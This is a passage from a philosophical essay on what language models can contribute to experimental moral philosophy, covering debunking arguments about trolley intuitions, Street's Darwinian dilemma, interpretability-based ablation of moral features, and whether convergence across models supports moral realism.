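Other philosophers have looked for constructive uses for such data. In *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) examine four strategies, which they call parsimony, debunking, triangulation and pluralism.

Parsimony gives some weight to any moral judgment that the people affected by an issue make consistently. In one study, people thought a parent had a responsibility to donate tissue to a sick child mainly because the parent was the only suitable donor, not because they were biologically related. Earp and colleagues would count this as a reason, though not a decisive one, against theories that base the responsibility on biology. A model's agreement adds no further weight of this kind, because the model has no child and will never need tissue.

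Debunking gives us reason to discount a judgment by showing that something irrelevant influences it. People who watched a video of a child's finger being pricked thought the child was in more pain if they believed the child was called Samuel rather than Samantha. That gives us reason to distrust a judgment that boys and girls with similar injuries need different pain treatment. Debunking can also fail. Doctors turned out to draw the line between killing and letting die by what the patient wanted, much as lay people do, which counts against the suspicion that lay people draw it there because they know little medicine.

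This strategy suits models best. Researchers can change the name in thousands of otherwise identical cases, then remove information about sex inside the model and see whether the difference in pain ratings disappears. If it does, a hospital should be wary of the model's ratings. The nurses' ratings might still be free of the bias and would need a separate test.

Triangulation deals with conflicts between experts and the public. Roseanna Sommers found that lay people tend to think someone can consent even when they have been deceived, while under the law they generally can't. Since lay people sit on juries, we might educate jurors, reform the law or do both. Earp and colleagues suggest asking what the concept of consent is for. A model could help find the disagreement, since it has learned from both legal opinions and ordinary conversation. But if its answers match the lawyers' view, that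 may only be because its developers rewarded answers that sound like a lawyer's.

Pluralism applies when people disagree and there are equally good reasons on each side. Participants in one study were asked at which stage of dying they would want doctors to declare them dead. Their answers varied widely, and most matched one of three criteria that bioethicists already discuss. If people should be free to choose their own criterion, these answers help to decide which options to offer. A model doesn't have to plan for its own death, and if it always recommends the same criterion, its answers leave out the variety that makes pluralism attractive.

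### Self-knowledge and useful concepts

Regina Rini, in *Making Psychology Normatively Significant* (2013), argues that psychology can inform moral reflection but not replace it. On her view, moral thought aims to get beyond individual inclinations to norms that people can share. We can't always tell by introspection whether a judgment goes beyond our own inclinations, and psychology can provide that self-knowledge. For example, someone might learn that they judge lateness more harshly in colleagues with a foreign accent, but what they should do about it would still be a normative question.

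Finding an inclination in a model isn't self-knowledge in this sense, but it might prompt us to look for the same inclination in ourselves, particularly if the model learned it from our writing. The finding also matters to anyone who takes the model's advice, because they may be adopting an inclination they would reject if they knew about it.

Matthew Lindauer argues in *Experimental Philosophy and the Fruitfulness of Normative Concepts* (2020) that we can evaluate a normative concept by how well it helps solve practical problems, and that experiments can measure this. For example, researchers could give mock jurors two definitions of consent and see which one leads them to protect victims of fraud without convicting people over trivial lies. We would still have to decide what a definition of consent ought to do.

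Models could serve as cheap mock jurors in a first round, exposing ambiguous wording before anyone recruits people. But the concept still has to work for human jurors, who get tired, argue and dislike some defendants. The exception is a concept that a model will apply itself. If a hospital uses a model to check whether patients have given valid consent, testing a definition of valid consent on that model directly tests whether the definition works.

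### Models in place of participants

Some psychologists have considered using models instead of human participants. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. Models are also quicker and cheaper to survey than people, and boredom doesn't affect their answers.

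A language model can match people's average answer without matching how much their answers vary, and many experiments study that variation. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) reran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six because the model gave almost the same answer every time to questions on which people differ.

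*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 500 moral questions and compared their reasons as well as their verdicts with people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the majority human verdict 88–89% of the time, but often for different reasons. In one question, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. On questions about excuses like this one, "irrelevant" was people's most common reason, at 38%, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also appealed to promise-keeping much less often than people did.

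The models' reasons differed from people's only slightly more than people's reasons differed from each other's. When people chose from a list of principles to explain why an act was wrong, the overlap between two people's choices averaged 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap between a person and a model was 0.35. Between the three models it was 0.69, which again suggests that models vary less than people. The human sample was also small, with five annotators from similar Central European backgrounds.

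The important question for a philosopher is whether a model can predict results that nobody has published yet. Knobe's result was valuable because it surprised people, but a model that reproduces it today may only be repeating its training data. A fair test would compare the model's predictions for new experiments with the answers people then give. A model that passed could forecast human opinion well enough to replace some surveys. Its forecasts would still be no better as moral evidence than the opinions themselves, and the strategies that give weight to people's views because the decision affects them would still require asking those people.

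### What a model could add to reflective equilibrium

Nearly all of these proposals end in reflective equilibrium. Earp and colleagues distinguish a narrow version, which brings judgments about cases into line with moral theory, from a wide one that also includes background theories, relevant facts and expert opinion. When a principle and a judgment conflict, T. M. Scanlon advises asking whether we have more reason to revise the principle or to give up the judgment.

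Experiments can reveal conflicts between a moral theory and people's intuitions. Rawls argued that people in his original position would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana, 2024) describes experiments from the 1980s in which participants overwhelmingly preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Rawls's supporters can reply that the participants, unlike the people in his original position, weren't idealised. But they still need to explain why so many people find the other principle fairer.

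Richard Brandt objected that the method's result "may be no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". Earp and colleagues answer that the judgments we start from need some credibility of their own, and that experiments can help identify judgments that don't depend on particular irrelevant factors. Passing such a test gives a judgment only weak support, since a prejudice can also be very stable. If a model's training text contains that prejudice, its answers may be just as stable.

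A model could still make the work more thorough. A philosopher who accepts Rawls's principle could use a model to generate hundreds of cases in which the principle conflicts with a guaranteed minimum, judge them in different wordings and orders, and set aside those on which her verdict changes. The model's verdicts on the remaining cases shouldn't count as extra votes. But researchers could look inside the model to see which facts change its verdicts, and might find that they favour a guaranteed minimum mainly when a case hints that the poorest people are lazy. The philosopher could then remove the hints and see whether her own verdicts changed too. If they did, she would have to decide whether laziness ought to affect what people are owed.

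## Arguments that explain a moral belief away

A philosopher who discovers that hints about laziness have been driving her verdicts on welfare may stop trusting those verdicts. She hasn't found a mistake in her reasoning. She has found a cause of her judgments, and if she thinks laziness has no bearing on what people are owed, it is the wrong sort of cause. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument, and it has a simple form:

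1. (Causal premise) Someone holds a moral belief because of a certain cause.
2. (Off-track premise) That cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless the person has some independent support for it.

Such an argument concludes only that the belief is unjustified, so the belief may still be true. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives us no reason to think the room is at 20°C, but the room may happen to be. Learning that someone believes *p* should multiply our odds on *p* by P(belief | *p*) / P(belief | not-*p*), the chance that they would believe it if it were true divided by the chance that they would believe it if it were false. The stuck thermometer reads 20°C whatever the temperature, so both chances are 1 and the odds don't change. If the cause of a belief is only partly independent of the truth, the ratio moves closer to 1 without reaching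 it, so the belief is weaker evidence but still some evidence.

Selective debunking arguments target only some moral beliefs, so someone making one can rely on the remaining beliefs to decide which causes are irrelevant. Global arguments target all moral beliefs at once, which leaves none to rely on for that decision.

### The switch and the footbridge

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene developed the best-known selective argument, which concerns two versions of the trolley problem. Most people approve of diverting the trolley from five workmen towards one (the switch case) but disapprove of pushing a large stranger off a bridge to stop it (the footbridge case). Philosophers had spent decades looking for a principle that would justify the difference when Greene looked for its psychological cause. According to his dual-process theory, an automatic emotional response makes us object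 to pushing the stranger, while slower, controlled reasoning leads us to approve of sacrificing one person to save five.

Brain scans are too noisy to compare just two cases, so Greene's team sorted dozens of dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A dilemma was personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group, and not merely by redirecting an existing threat. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes the experiments. In the first, published in 2001, nine people in a scanner judged 14 personal dilemmas, 19 impersonal ones and 20 that had nothing to do with morality. A second experiment tested nine more people, and a 2004 study added another 32. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning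 and working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than those who disapproved, averaging 6.8 seconds compared with 5.0, as if they first had to overcome an emotional response.

The difference in response times was an artifact of averaging across cases. Some of the personal "dilemmas" had an obvious answer. In one, a young architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone said no at once, which lowered the average time for disapproval. Suppose ten people judge a hard case, five approving and five disapproving, and all take 7 seconds. The same ten then reject the architect's plan in 3 seconds each. The average time for approval is 7 seconds and the average for disapproval is (5 × 7 + 10 × 3)/15, or about 4.3 seconds, even though both answers took equally long in the hard case.

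McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data and found no difference in response times in cases where saving more lives really conflicted with other considerations. Greene accepted this in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), but pointed to other evidence for his theory. A distracting mental task slowed people's judgments in favour of sacrificing one person but not their judgments against it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, approved of such sacrifices about five times as often as healthy people did.

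This evidence has gaps too. The theory would also lead us to expect the distracting task to reduce how often people approved of the sacrifice, but Berker notes that it didn't. Activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion, accompanied approval of personal harms, so that approval may involve emotion. When Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas, a majority classified only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones as choices between a deontological option and a consequentialist one. Even so, Berker allows that something like the dual-process theory may well be true.

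Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of our history people lived in small groups and could only hurt each other at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong immediate aversion to such violence. He sees no moral significance in whether a killer uses a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries. He concludes that we should ignore our aversion to pushing the stranger and count the lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as both a negative and a positive use of experiments, since Singer discards one set of intuitions to rely on another.

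### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Berker thinks that the brain scans add nothing to this argument. Many philosophers have thought that emotions help us notice what matters morally, so a judgment's origin in emotion doesn't show that it is unreliable. We can't dismiss the judgment as a mental shortcut either. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability goes wrong because they can calculate the right answer, but in ethics we disagree about what the right answer is. Appealing to evolution doesn't separate the two kinds of intuition, because evolution presumably also helped produce our willingness to count lives and our ability to do mathematics.

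The remaining argument is that our response to the footbridge case depends on how personal the harm is, and that this is morally irrelevant. Berker points out that the argument is just as good if we delete every mention of emotion, or if one brain system produces both verdicts. The argument therefore depends on a judgment about moral relevance that we make by reflection, not experiment. Deontologists can make such judgments too. They can say that consequentialist reasoning leaves out something relevant, for example that the five workmen are separate people and nobody suffers the sum of their losses.

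In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he labelled a work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that his argument needs a moral premise from outside science, but he maintains that science still contributes. For example, the premise that a defendant's race ought not to matter doesn't by itself show that juries in capital cases decide unfairly. Researchers also had to find that race affects those decisions.

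Greene's next example challenges people's values more directly. A half-brother and half-sister in Britain met as adults and fell in love. Greene asks us to suppose that both have been sterilised. Perhaps we find their relationship repulsive because our ancestors' children were healthier when close relatives avoided sex with each other. If so, the repulsion seems a poor reason to condemn a couple who will have no children. Greene admits that someone might still find a different reason.

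Greene then applies the same reasoning to the footbridge case, using an experiment that didn't involve a scanner. Separate groups judged four versions of the case. Approval was 31% when the agent pushed the stranger by hand, 33% when the agent used a pole, 59% when the agent dropped the stranger through a trapdoor by hitting a switch on the bridge, and 63% when the switch was somewhere else. Approval depended on "personal force", roughly whether the agent's own muscles move the victim. Few people, whatever their moral theory, would say that this matters in itself. He concludes that judgments about trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

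The causal premise has held up well since. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* reports a replication in 45 countries that found the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* similarly reports that people in 42 countries ranked three trolley cases in the same order, though people in Eastern countries were less willing to accept a sacrifice at all. These results make it more likely that personal force influences human moral judgement generally, but they don't make it any more morally relevant, because people everywhere could be making the same mistake.

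Greene is right that a moral argument can depend on an empirical finding, and Berker is right about the scans. Greene himself says that neuroscience matters to his argument only as one source of support for the dual-process theory. But the argument supports consequentialism less than he hopes. If personal force is irrelevant, pushing the stranger and dropping him through a trapdoor deserve the same verdict, but that doesn't tell us which verdict. Perhaps both are permissible, or perhaps both are wrong and using a switch to open the trapdoor only makes the killing feel less wrong.

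The cases also differ in ways that many philosophers do think relevant. *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that the stranger's death can be seen as a means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Greene found in experiments that people respond to this difference as well.

*Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. The title compares our automatic responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary scenes but may fail in unusual ones. In his reply to Berker, Greene adds that consequentialists judge trolley cases by the number of deaths, so personal force doesn't affect their judgments. That is true, but someone who counts only deaths ignores every other feature of a case, relevant or not. To tell whether they are right to ignore those features,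 we have to decide which ones matter, and consequentialists and deontologists already disagree about that.

### Street's dilemma for realists

Singer and Greene leave many moral beliefs unchallenged. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, considers what follows if natural selection has influenced nearly all of them. People almost everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Selection probably shaped these judgments indirectly, by acting on simpler inclinations, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views about killing children would probably be different. Street is sceptical about the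 details of this evolutionary explanation but confident of its outline.

Realists have to say how these pressures relate to moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes. Suppose they say there is no relation. Street compares forming moral beliefs this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong. Appealing to reflection doesn't help, because we reflect by testing some moral judgments against others, and evolution has influenced all of them.

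Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, it has a better rival. On the rival account, judging that we should repay help was useful because it got our ancestors to repay help, much as a reflex is useful because it gets a hand off a hot surface. This account doesn't have to assume that the judgment is true to explain why we make it, so the moral truths in the tracking account are superfluous.

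Street argues against realism and doesn't conclude that cruelty is acceptable. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, we should expect our attitudes to roughly match them. Richard Joyce uses similar premises to argue for the bleaker conclusion that all our moral judgments are unjustified.

Some realists defend tracking. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it all fail. Tracking is most plausible if moral facts are natural facts of the kind Boyd described, since our ancestors' survival could well have depended on noticing what damages trust or friendship. Street replies that naturalist views that are realist in her sense still face the dilemma.

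David Enoch gives a different reply. He accepts that selection didn't track moral truths but denies that a match between them and our beliefs would be a coincidence. He says survival is at least somewhat good, so when selection pushed us towards beliefs that help us survive, it also pushed us towards beliefs that are often true. Philosophers call this a third-factor reply because a third thing, here survival, is connected to both the beliefs and their truth. Erik Wielenberg uses our mental capacities as the third factor. He argues that any creature able to wonder whether it has rights does have them, because of abilities like that one, so the same abilities explain both the belief and its truth.

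These replies rely on a moral claim, such as that survival is good, which evolution would have led us to accept whether or not it was true. A lion could similarly argue that killing rivals' cubs is good, that selection favoured beliefs that encourage it, and that lions' moral beliefs are therefore often true. Enoch's defenders can answer that we also can't show that eyesight is reliable without relying on our senses. But we can use our senses to catch errors in eyesight, as when a straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight. It is hard to see how the lion could use the third-factor argument to discover that its moral beliefs were wrong.

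### Whether debunking proves too much

Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. The handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Most people find the second conclusion, that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes, much harder to accept.

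Katia Vavova explains more generally why global debunking runs into trouble. The debunker may mean that we have no reason, independent of all our moral beliefs, to trust them. That is true, but we also have no reason to trust our senses that is independent of all our senses and reasoning, so the argument leads to scepticism about everything. Or the debunker may mean that we have positive reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. Showing that requires some idea of what the moral truths are, just as showing that Street's boat has missed Bermuda requires knowing roughly where Bermuda is. A global debunker can't rely on any such idea, having asked us to set aside all our moral beliefs.

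I find no easy way for a global debunker to escape this, but it doesn't put ethics on a level with perception.

We explain why eyesight works partly by citing the objects we see, which reflect light into our eyes. Many moral realists think moral facts have no effects, so they can't cite those facts as causes of our moral beliefs.

Regina Rini raises a regress problem for selective arguments. To debunk the footbridge verdict, we rely on the judgment that personal force is irrelevant. That judgment has a psychological cause too, and we can ask whether the cause is off track. Answering that requires another moral judgment, which has its own cause, and so on. Unless we can stop the regress, an argument against one moral belief threatens to become an argument against them all. Berker makes a similar point in a footnote, wondering whether we should next scan people's brains while they judge which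 factors are relevant, and then again while they judge the results.

But being able to question a judgment isn't a reason to doubt it. Rejecting the premise that race is irrelevant to guilt takes more than pointing out that our acceptance of it has some cause, since true beliefs have causes too. Selective debunking can therefore stop when it reaches judgments that both sides share and neither has a particular reason to distrust. Greene's premise about personal force is probably one of these judgments, but the premise that only the number of deaths matters isn't.

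### Using a model to debunk a human intuition

Experiments on models could supply the causal premise of a selective argument. Suppose that a model says it is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge. Researchers find a direction that tracks personal force and ablate it, and the model now says that pushing him is permissible. Its answers about how many people will die, whether the stranger consented and whether his death is a means of saving the others are all unchanged. Someone might argue:

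1. The model's verdict changes when researchers remove its information about personal force and nothing else.
2. (Bridge premise) Personal force makes no difference to whether the act is wrong.
3. So the model's verdict depends on something irrelevant.
4. (Shared mechanism) People's verdict on the footbridge depends on personal force in the same way.
5. So people's verdict is not a good reason to think that the act is wrong.

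The experiment supports line 1, although the direction may encode more than its label suggests. If it also encodes whether the agent meant to kill, removing it also removes information that is probably relevant. Line 2 rests on armchair reasoning, as Berker would insist. Without line 4, the argument ends at line 3 and supports no conclusion about people.

Line 4 requires only that the same feature play the same part in producing the verdict in models and in people, not that models and brains be built alike. A model could give the same verdicts as people without meeting this requirement. In most stories, a character who uses someone's body as a means also applies personal force to them. People might object to using someone as a means, while the model might have learned to respond to personal force, since either cue predicts the condemnation in the text. Ablating the model's representation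 of personal force would then reverse its verdict even if personal force had no influence on people's judgments.

The result could still make line 4 more likely. Suppose we start with a probability of 20% for line 4, and think the result is twice as likely if people share the mechanism as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is (0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or about 33%. That would justify running an experiment on people, but not telling them to give up their intuition.

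The experiment on people would be like Greene's comparison of the pole with the trapdoor. If it showed that personal force changes people's verdicts, it would support line 4 directly, and we could drop the model from the argument. Berker describes a similar role for neuroscience. A mathematician may find a proof because a friend suggested trying a particular theorem, but the suggestion isn't part of the proof.

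Language models could be unusually useful for finding what influences moral judgments. Researchers can ablate thousands of features across thousands of cases, and might find influences that nobody had thought to look for in a survey. For instance, a model might rate a hit-and-run driver's conduct as worse when the story gives the victim's name. Ablation also has an advantage over rewriting the story, because replacing a push with a trapdoor adds machinery and a short delay, whereas an ideal ablation would remove only the push. No current method is known to be that precise, so researchers would do well to use both ablation and rewriting.

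Finding a human intuition in a language model can't easily rescue that intuition from debunking either. The model learned the objection to pushing the stranger from people, whose objection may come from an evolved emotion. The objection could therefore have an evolutionary origin even though the model has no amygdala and never lived in a small band of hunters.

### Whether training undermines the model's own verdicts

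A debunking argument seems to apply to a model's moral concept. The model calls cruelty wrong because training rewarded it first for predicting text and then for giving answers that raters liked. Neither reward depended on whether cruelty is wrong, so the model's verdict would seem worthless as evidence.

As it stands, this argument would also discredit the model's factual answers. The same training led the model to produce the answer that Paris is in France, and nobody checked its predictions against a map. That answer is still good evidence, because people's knowledge of where Paris is affects what they write, and a model that predicts their writing well will usually put Paris in the right place. Training on prediction passes on whatever connection the text has with the truth. To debunk the model's moral verdicts, we would have to show that moral writing has no such connection with moral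 truth.

Predicting text is very different from natural selection in this respect. On Street's account, selection rewarded behaviour that left more descendants, whatever anyone believed about right and wrong. Training rewards a model for matching what people have written, including about right and wrong. A tracking account of the model is therefore clearly correct if what the model tracks is human moral writing. Whether it also tracks moral truth depends on the people who wrote the text.

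Suppose that people answer yes-or-no moral questions correctly with probability *r*, and that a model matches their answers with probability *m*, whether or not they are right. The model is right when it matches a correct answer or departs from a mistaken one, so its probability of being right is *rm* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*). If *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.9, that probability is 0.74. If *r* is 0.5, meaning that people do no better than chance, it is 0.5 for any value of *m*. When people do better than chance, a perfect copy does as well as they do and an imperfect one does worse. A model that combines many people's judgments might cancel out some of their errors, but that depends on how independent the errors are.

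The global arguments therefore apply to the model through the human beliefs it learned from. If evolution has left human moral beliefs off track, the model has learned from unreliable beliefs. If Enoch is right that human moral beliefs are often true because survival is good, that connection to the truth carries over to the model. A developer might add a third factor from training, arguing that raters reward helpful answers and helping people is good, so the model's values are often right. But a tobacco company that rewarded its model for encouraging people to smoke could argue in the same way that encouraging smoking is good, so its model's values are often right.

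If Street is right that moral truths depend on our attitudes, a model trained on a vast record of those attitudes may offer some evidence about moral truths, but that evidence is limited. On the constructivist view that Street uses as an example, what a person has reason to do depends on the judgments that this person would hold in reflective equilibrium. A model learns from what millions of people wrote, mostly without much reflection, so it could be wrong about what any one of them has reason to do.

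Whether the model inherits our *justification* is a separate question from whether its verdicts are good evidence, because a copy can be good evidence even if the copyist isn't justified in believing anything. A clerk who accurately copies a judgment in a language he can't read gives us good evidence of what the judge decided, but he has no opinion about the case. Lu argues that we should credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it can work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent, and that current language models don't meet this standard. If so, the model has no moral beliefs of its own to debunk, and the debunking argument concerns only whether we should rely on its verdicts. If future models do meet the standard, they could assess their own training much as Street asks us to assess our evolution, and they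 would face the same worry that the process they are assessing shaped the judgments they use to assess it.

The inheritance is least secure where training adds something that the text didn't contain. Raters may prefer a verdict because it sounds balanced or agrees with them. If a verdict appears only after post-training, and mainly because raters like it, we should discount it even if we trust the moral judgments in the original text. Researchers can test for this by comparing the base model with the finished one. They could also train a new model without any text that condemns a particular practice, such as dog fighting, and see whether it still condemns the practice based on what it learned about other kinds of cruelty. Developers can rerun part of a model's training with one cause removed, while Street had to rely on conjectures about our distant ancestors.

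New cases raise a different problem, since the model has no human verdict to copy and must generalize from its training. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether software may decide the order of its transplant list. The model generates an objection, which disappears when researchers ablate a feature for foreign-sounding product names. The software's name doesn't affect whether it would treat patients fairly, so the hospital should disregard the objection and look for better reasons on either side.

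## Whether agreement among models is evidence

Suppose the hospital asks four more models the same question, each from a different developer, and all their answers oppose letting software decide the order of the transplant list. One model might give that answer because of a quirk in its training, such as a reaction to foreign-sounding names. Five models are much less likely to share that quirk, so the optimist thinks the best explanation is that they are all responding to something real. The argument seems even stronger if researchers find the same moral structure inside the models, such as the "endorsement subspace" in the 13-model study.

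Scientists sometimes treat agreement among independent methods as evidence. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen ways of working out how many molecules a fixed amount of a substance contains. They drew on things as different as the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and the jiggling of tiny grains in water, and the answers roughly matched. Any one of the methods could have gone wrong, but they would have gone wrong in different ways, so their answers would have been very unlikely to match if there were no molecules.

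Moral realists have long made a similar argument from agreement among people. Societies with little contact with each other have condemned theft and betrayal within the group and admired courage and generosity. Michael Huemer adds that over the last few centuries much of the world has turned against slavery, torture and the subjection of women. He thinks the best explanation is that people are getting closer to the moral truth. Mackie drew the opposite conclusion from the differences between moral codes. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

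Anthropologists call one difficulty with such comparisons Galton's problem. In 1889 Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent of each other. Neighbouring societies copy each other, and related ones inherit customs from a common ancestor, so a custom found in a hundred societies may have been invented only a few times. The same problem arises with language models, where it is probably much worse.

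### Natural abstractions

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect separately trained models to share concepts. To predict when a kettle will boil, we need to know how much water it holds, how warm the water is and how powerful the heater is, but we don't need the position of each molecule. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the information about most systems that matters from far away likewise fits into a short summary, and these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as temperature or trees. If so, AI systems with very different designs should learn roughly the same concepts.

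*Natural Latents* (2025) gives exact conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept translates into another's. To illustrate them, suppose we flip a bent coin a thousand times. Once we know the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, the first five hundred flips don't help us predict the last five hundred. We could also estimate the bias closely from either half. Two people who saw different halves would therefore arrive at the same quantity, even if they gave it different names.

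It is less clear that wrongness is like the bias of a coin. If we split everything written in a slaveholding society into two halves and trained a model on each, both models could recover what the society condemned, and they would agree almost perfectly in condemning slaves who ran away. If the hypothesis is true, we have reason to expect models to share a concept of what people condemn, but the optimist still has to show that what people condemn is a good guide to what is wrong.

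### Platonic representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality" as they improve. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Their most striking evidence compares models trained only on text with models trained only on images. They gave the image models about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they listed the ten items each model placed nearest to it and counted how many appeared on both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists matched those of the image models.

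The highest score was 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1023, or 0.01, so the match is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score shows strong alignment or "poor alignment with major differences left to explain".

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several causes of convergence. The more tasks a network must handle, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best way, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. The paper also analyses an idealised world where images and sentences are both perfect records of the same events. In that world, a common type of network learns to make the similarity between two items *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to log[P(*a*, *b*)/(P(*a*)P(*b*))], which measures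 how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If lightning and thunder occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 10, apart from the constant, whether the network learned from pictures or from sentences.

Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they occur together in images and extracted another from language models. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. This agreement is impressive because cameras and writers record colour in different ways, much as Perrin studied molecules using different methods.

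A photograph can show a man riding off on a bicycle, but not whether it belongs to him or whether taking it would be wrong if it didn't. Huh and colleagues accept that some information is hard to put into an image, such as the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". The verdicts that a model learns about theft come from text, so when two language models agree about theft, we can't check them against another source, such as images. Even in the idealised world, they would converge on how often words like "theft" and "wrong" occur together in writing.

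In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since questioned how much models converge, because larger networks can seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. Wider networks have more numbers in each activation, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the layout of the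 whole space.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that it means much when two models give an item the same nearest neighbours. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be a bus and a lorry simply because there are no closer ones. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models still agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew, which suggests that fine-grained agreement comes largely from the data.

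The latest reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), is a little more favourable. The researchers linked all the items in each model's space with the shortest possible network of connections. The better the models were, the more of these links they shared, so the convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods. Most of the trend disappeared when the distances also had to match.

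Even if these results carry over to moral concepts, they give the optimist little help, because the evidence for agreement is strongest on broad distinctions that philosophers don't dispute. For example, two models might both place murder closer to assault than to gardening. Deciding whether breaking a promise is worse than causing a small injury requires finer distinctions, where the evidence that models converge is weakest.

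Similar activations may also be poor evidence that models are right. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' activations were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897, where 1 is the maximum) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang used a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the comparisons matter more than the individual figures. Still, if moral problems follow the overall pattern, models with similar activations might all be wrong.

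*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the shared structure but rejects the conclusion about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. The usual example is a frog that snaps at both flies and small dark pellets. The signal in its brain might mean "fly" or "fly or pellet", and finding the same signal in a second frog doesn't tell us which. Similarly, two models with matching directions for wrongness might both represent what is wrong, or both represent what is either wrong or widely condemned.

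### A proposed test of realism

Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes testing metaethical theories by looking for convergence across models. If moral realism is true, he expects moral features, such as fairness and harm, to remain stable across models with different random starting weights, architectures or sizes. If relativism is true, and morality depends on culture and mainly signals group membership, he expects moral features to cluster by culture and context.

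Neither prediction distinguishes the two theories. Models of every size and design can reproduce the astrological claim that people born under Leo are proud, and a feature for this claim could be perfectly stable even though the stars have no such influence. Finding the same feature in different architectures trained on the same text shows that it isn't an accident of one network, but the text could still explain it. A realist can also expect clusters by culture, because some cultures may be mistaken about morality, as some have been about medicine.

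Waldner leaves open what evidence would be enough to show that a feature is more than an artifact of training. He also describes a mixed hypothesis, in which a real moral structure exists but each culture perceives it in a compressed and distorted form. If this were true, researchers would find some stable features and some clusters, but they will probably find those whichever theory is true. To support the mixed hypothesis, they would have to say which features belong to the real structure and which are distortions. A feature that most cultures share could still be a distortion, since most cultures once accepted slavery.

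### Five witnesses

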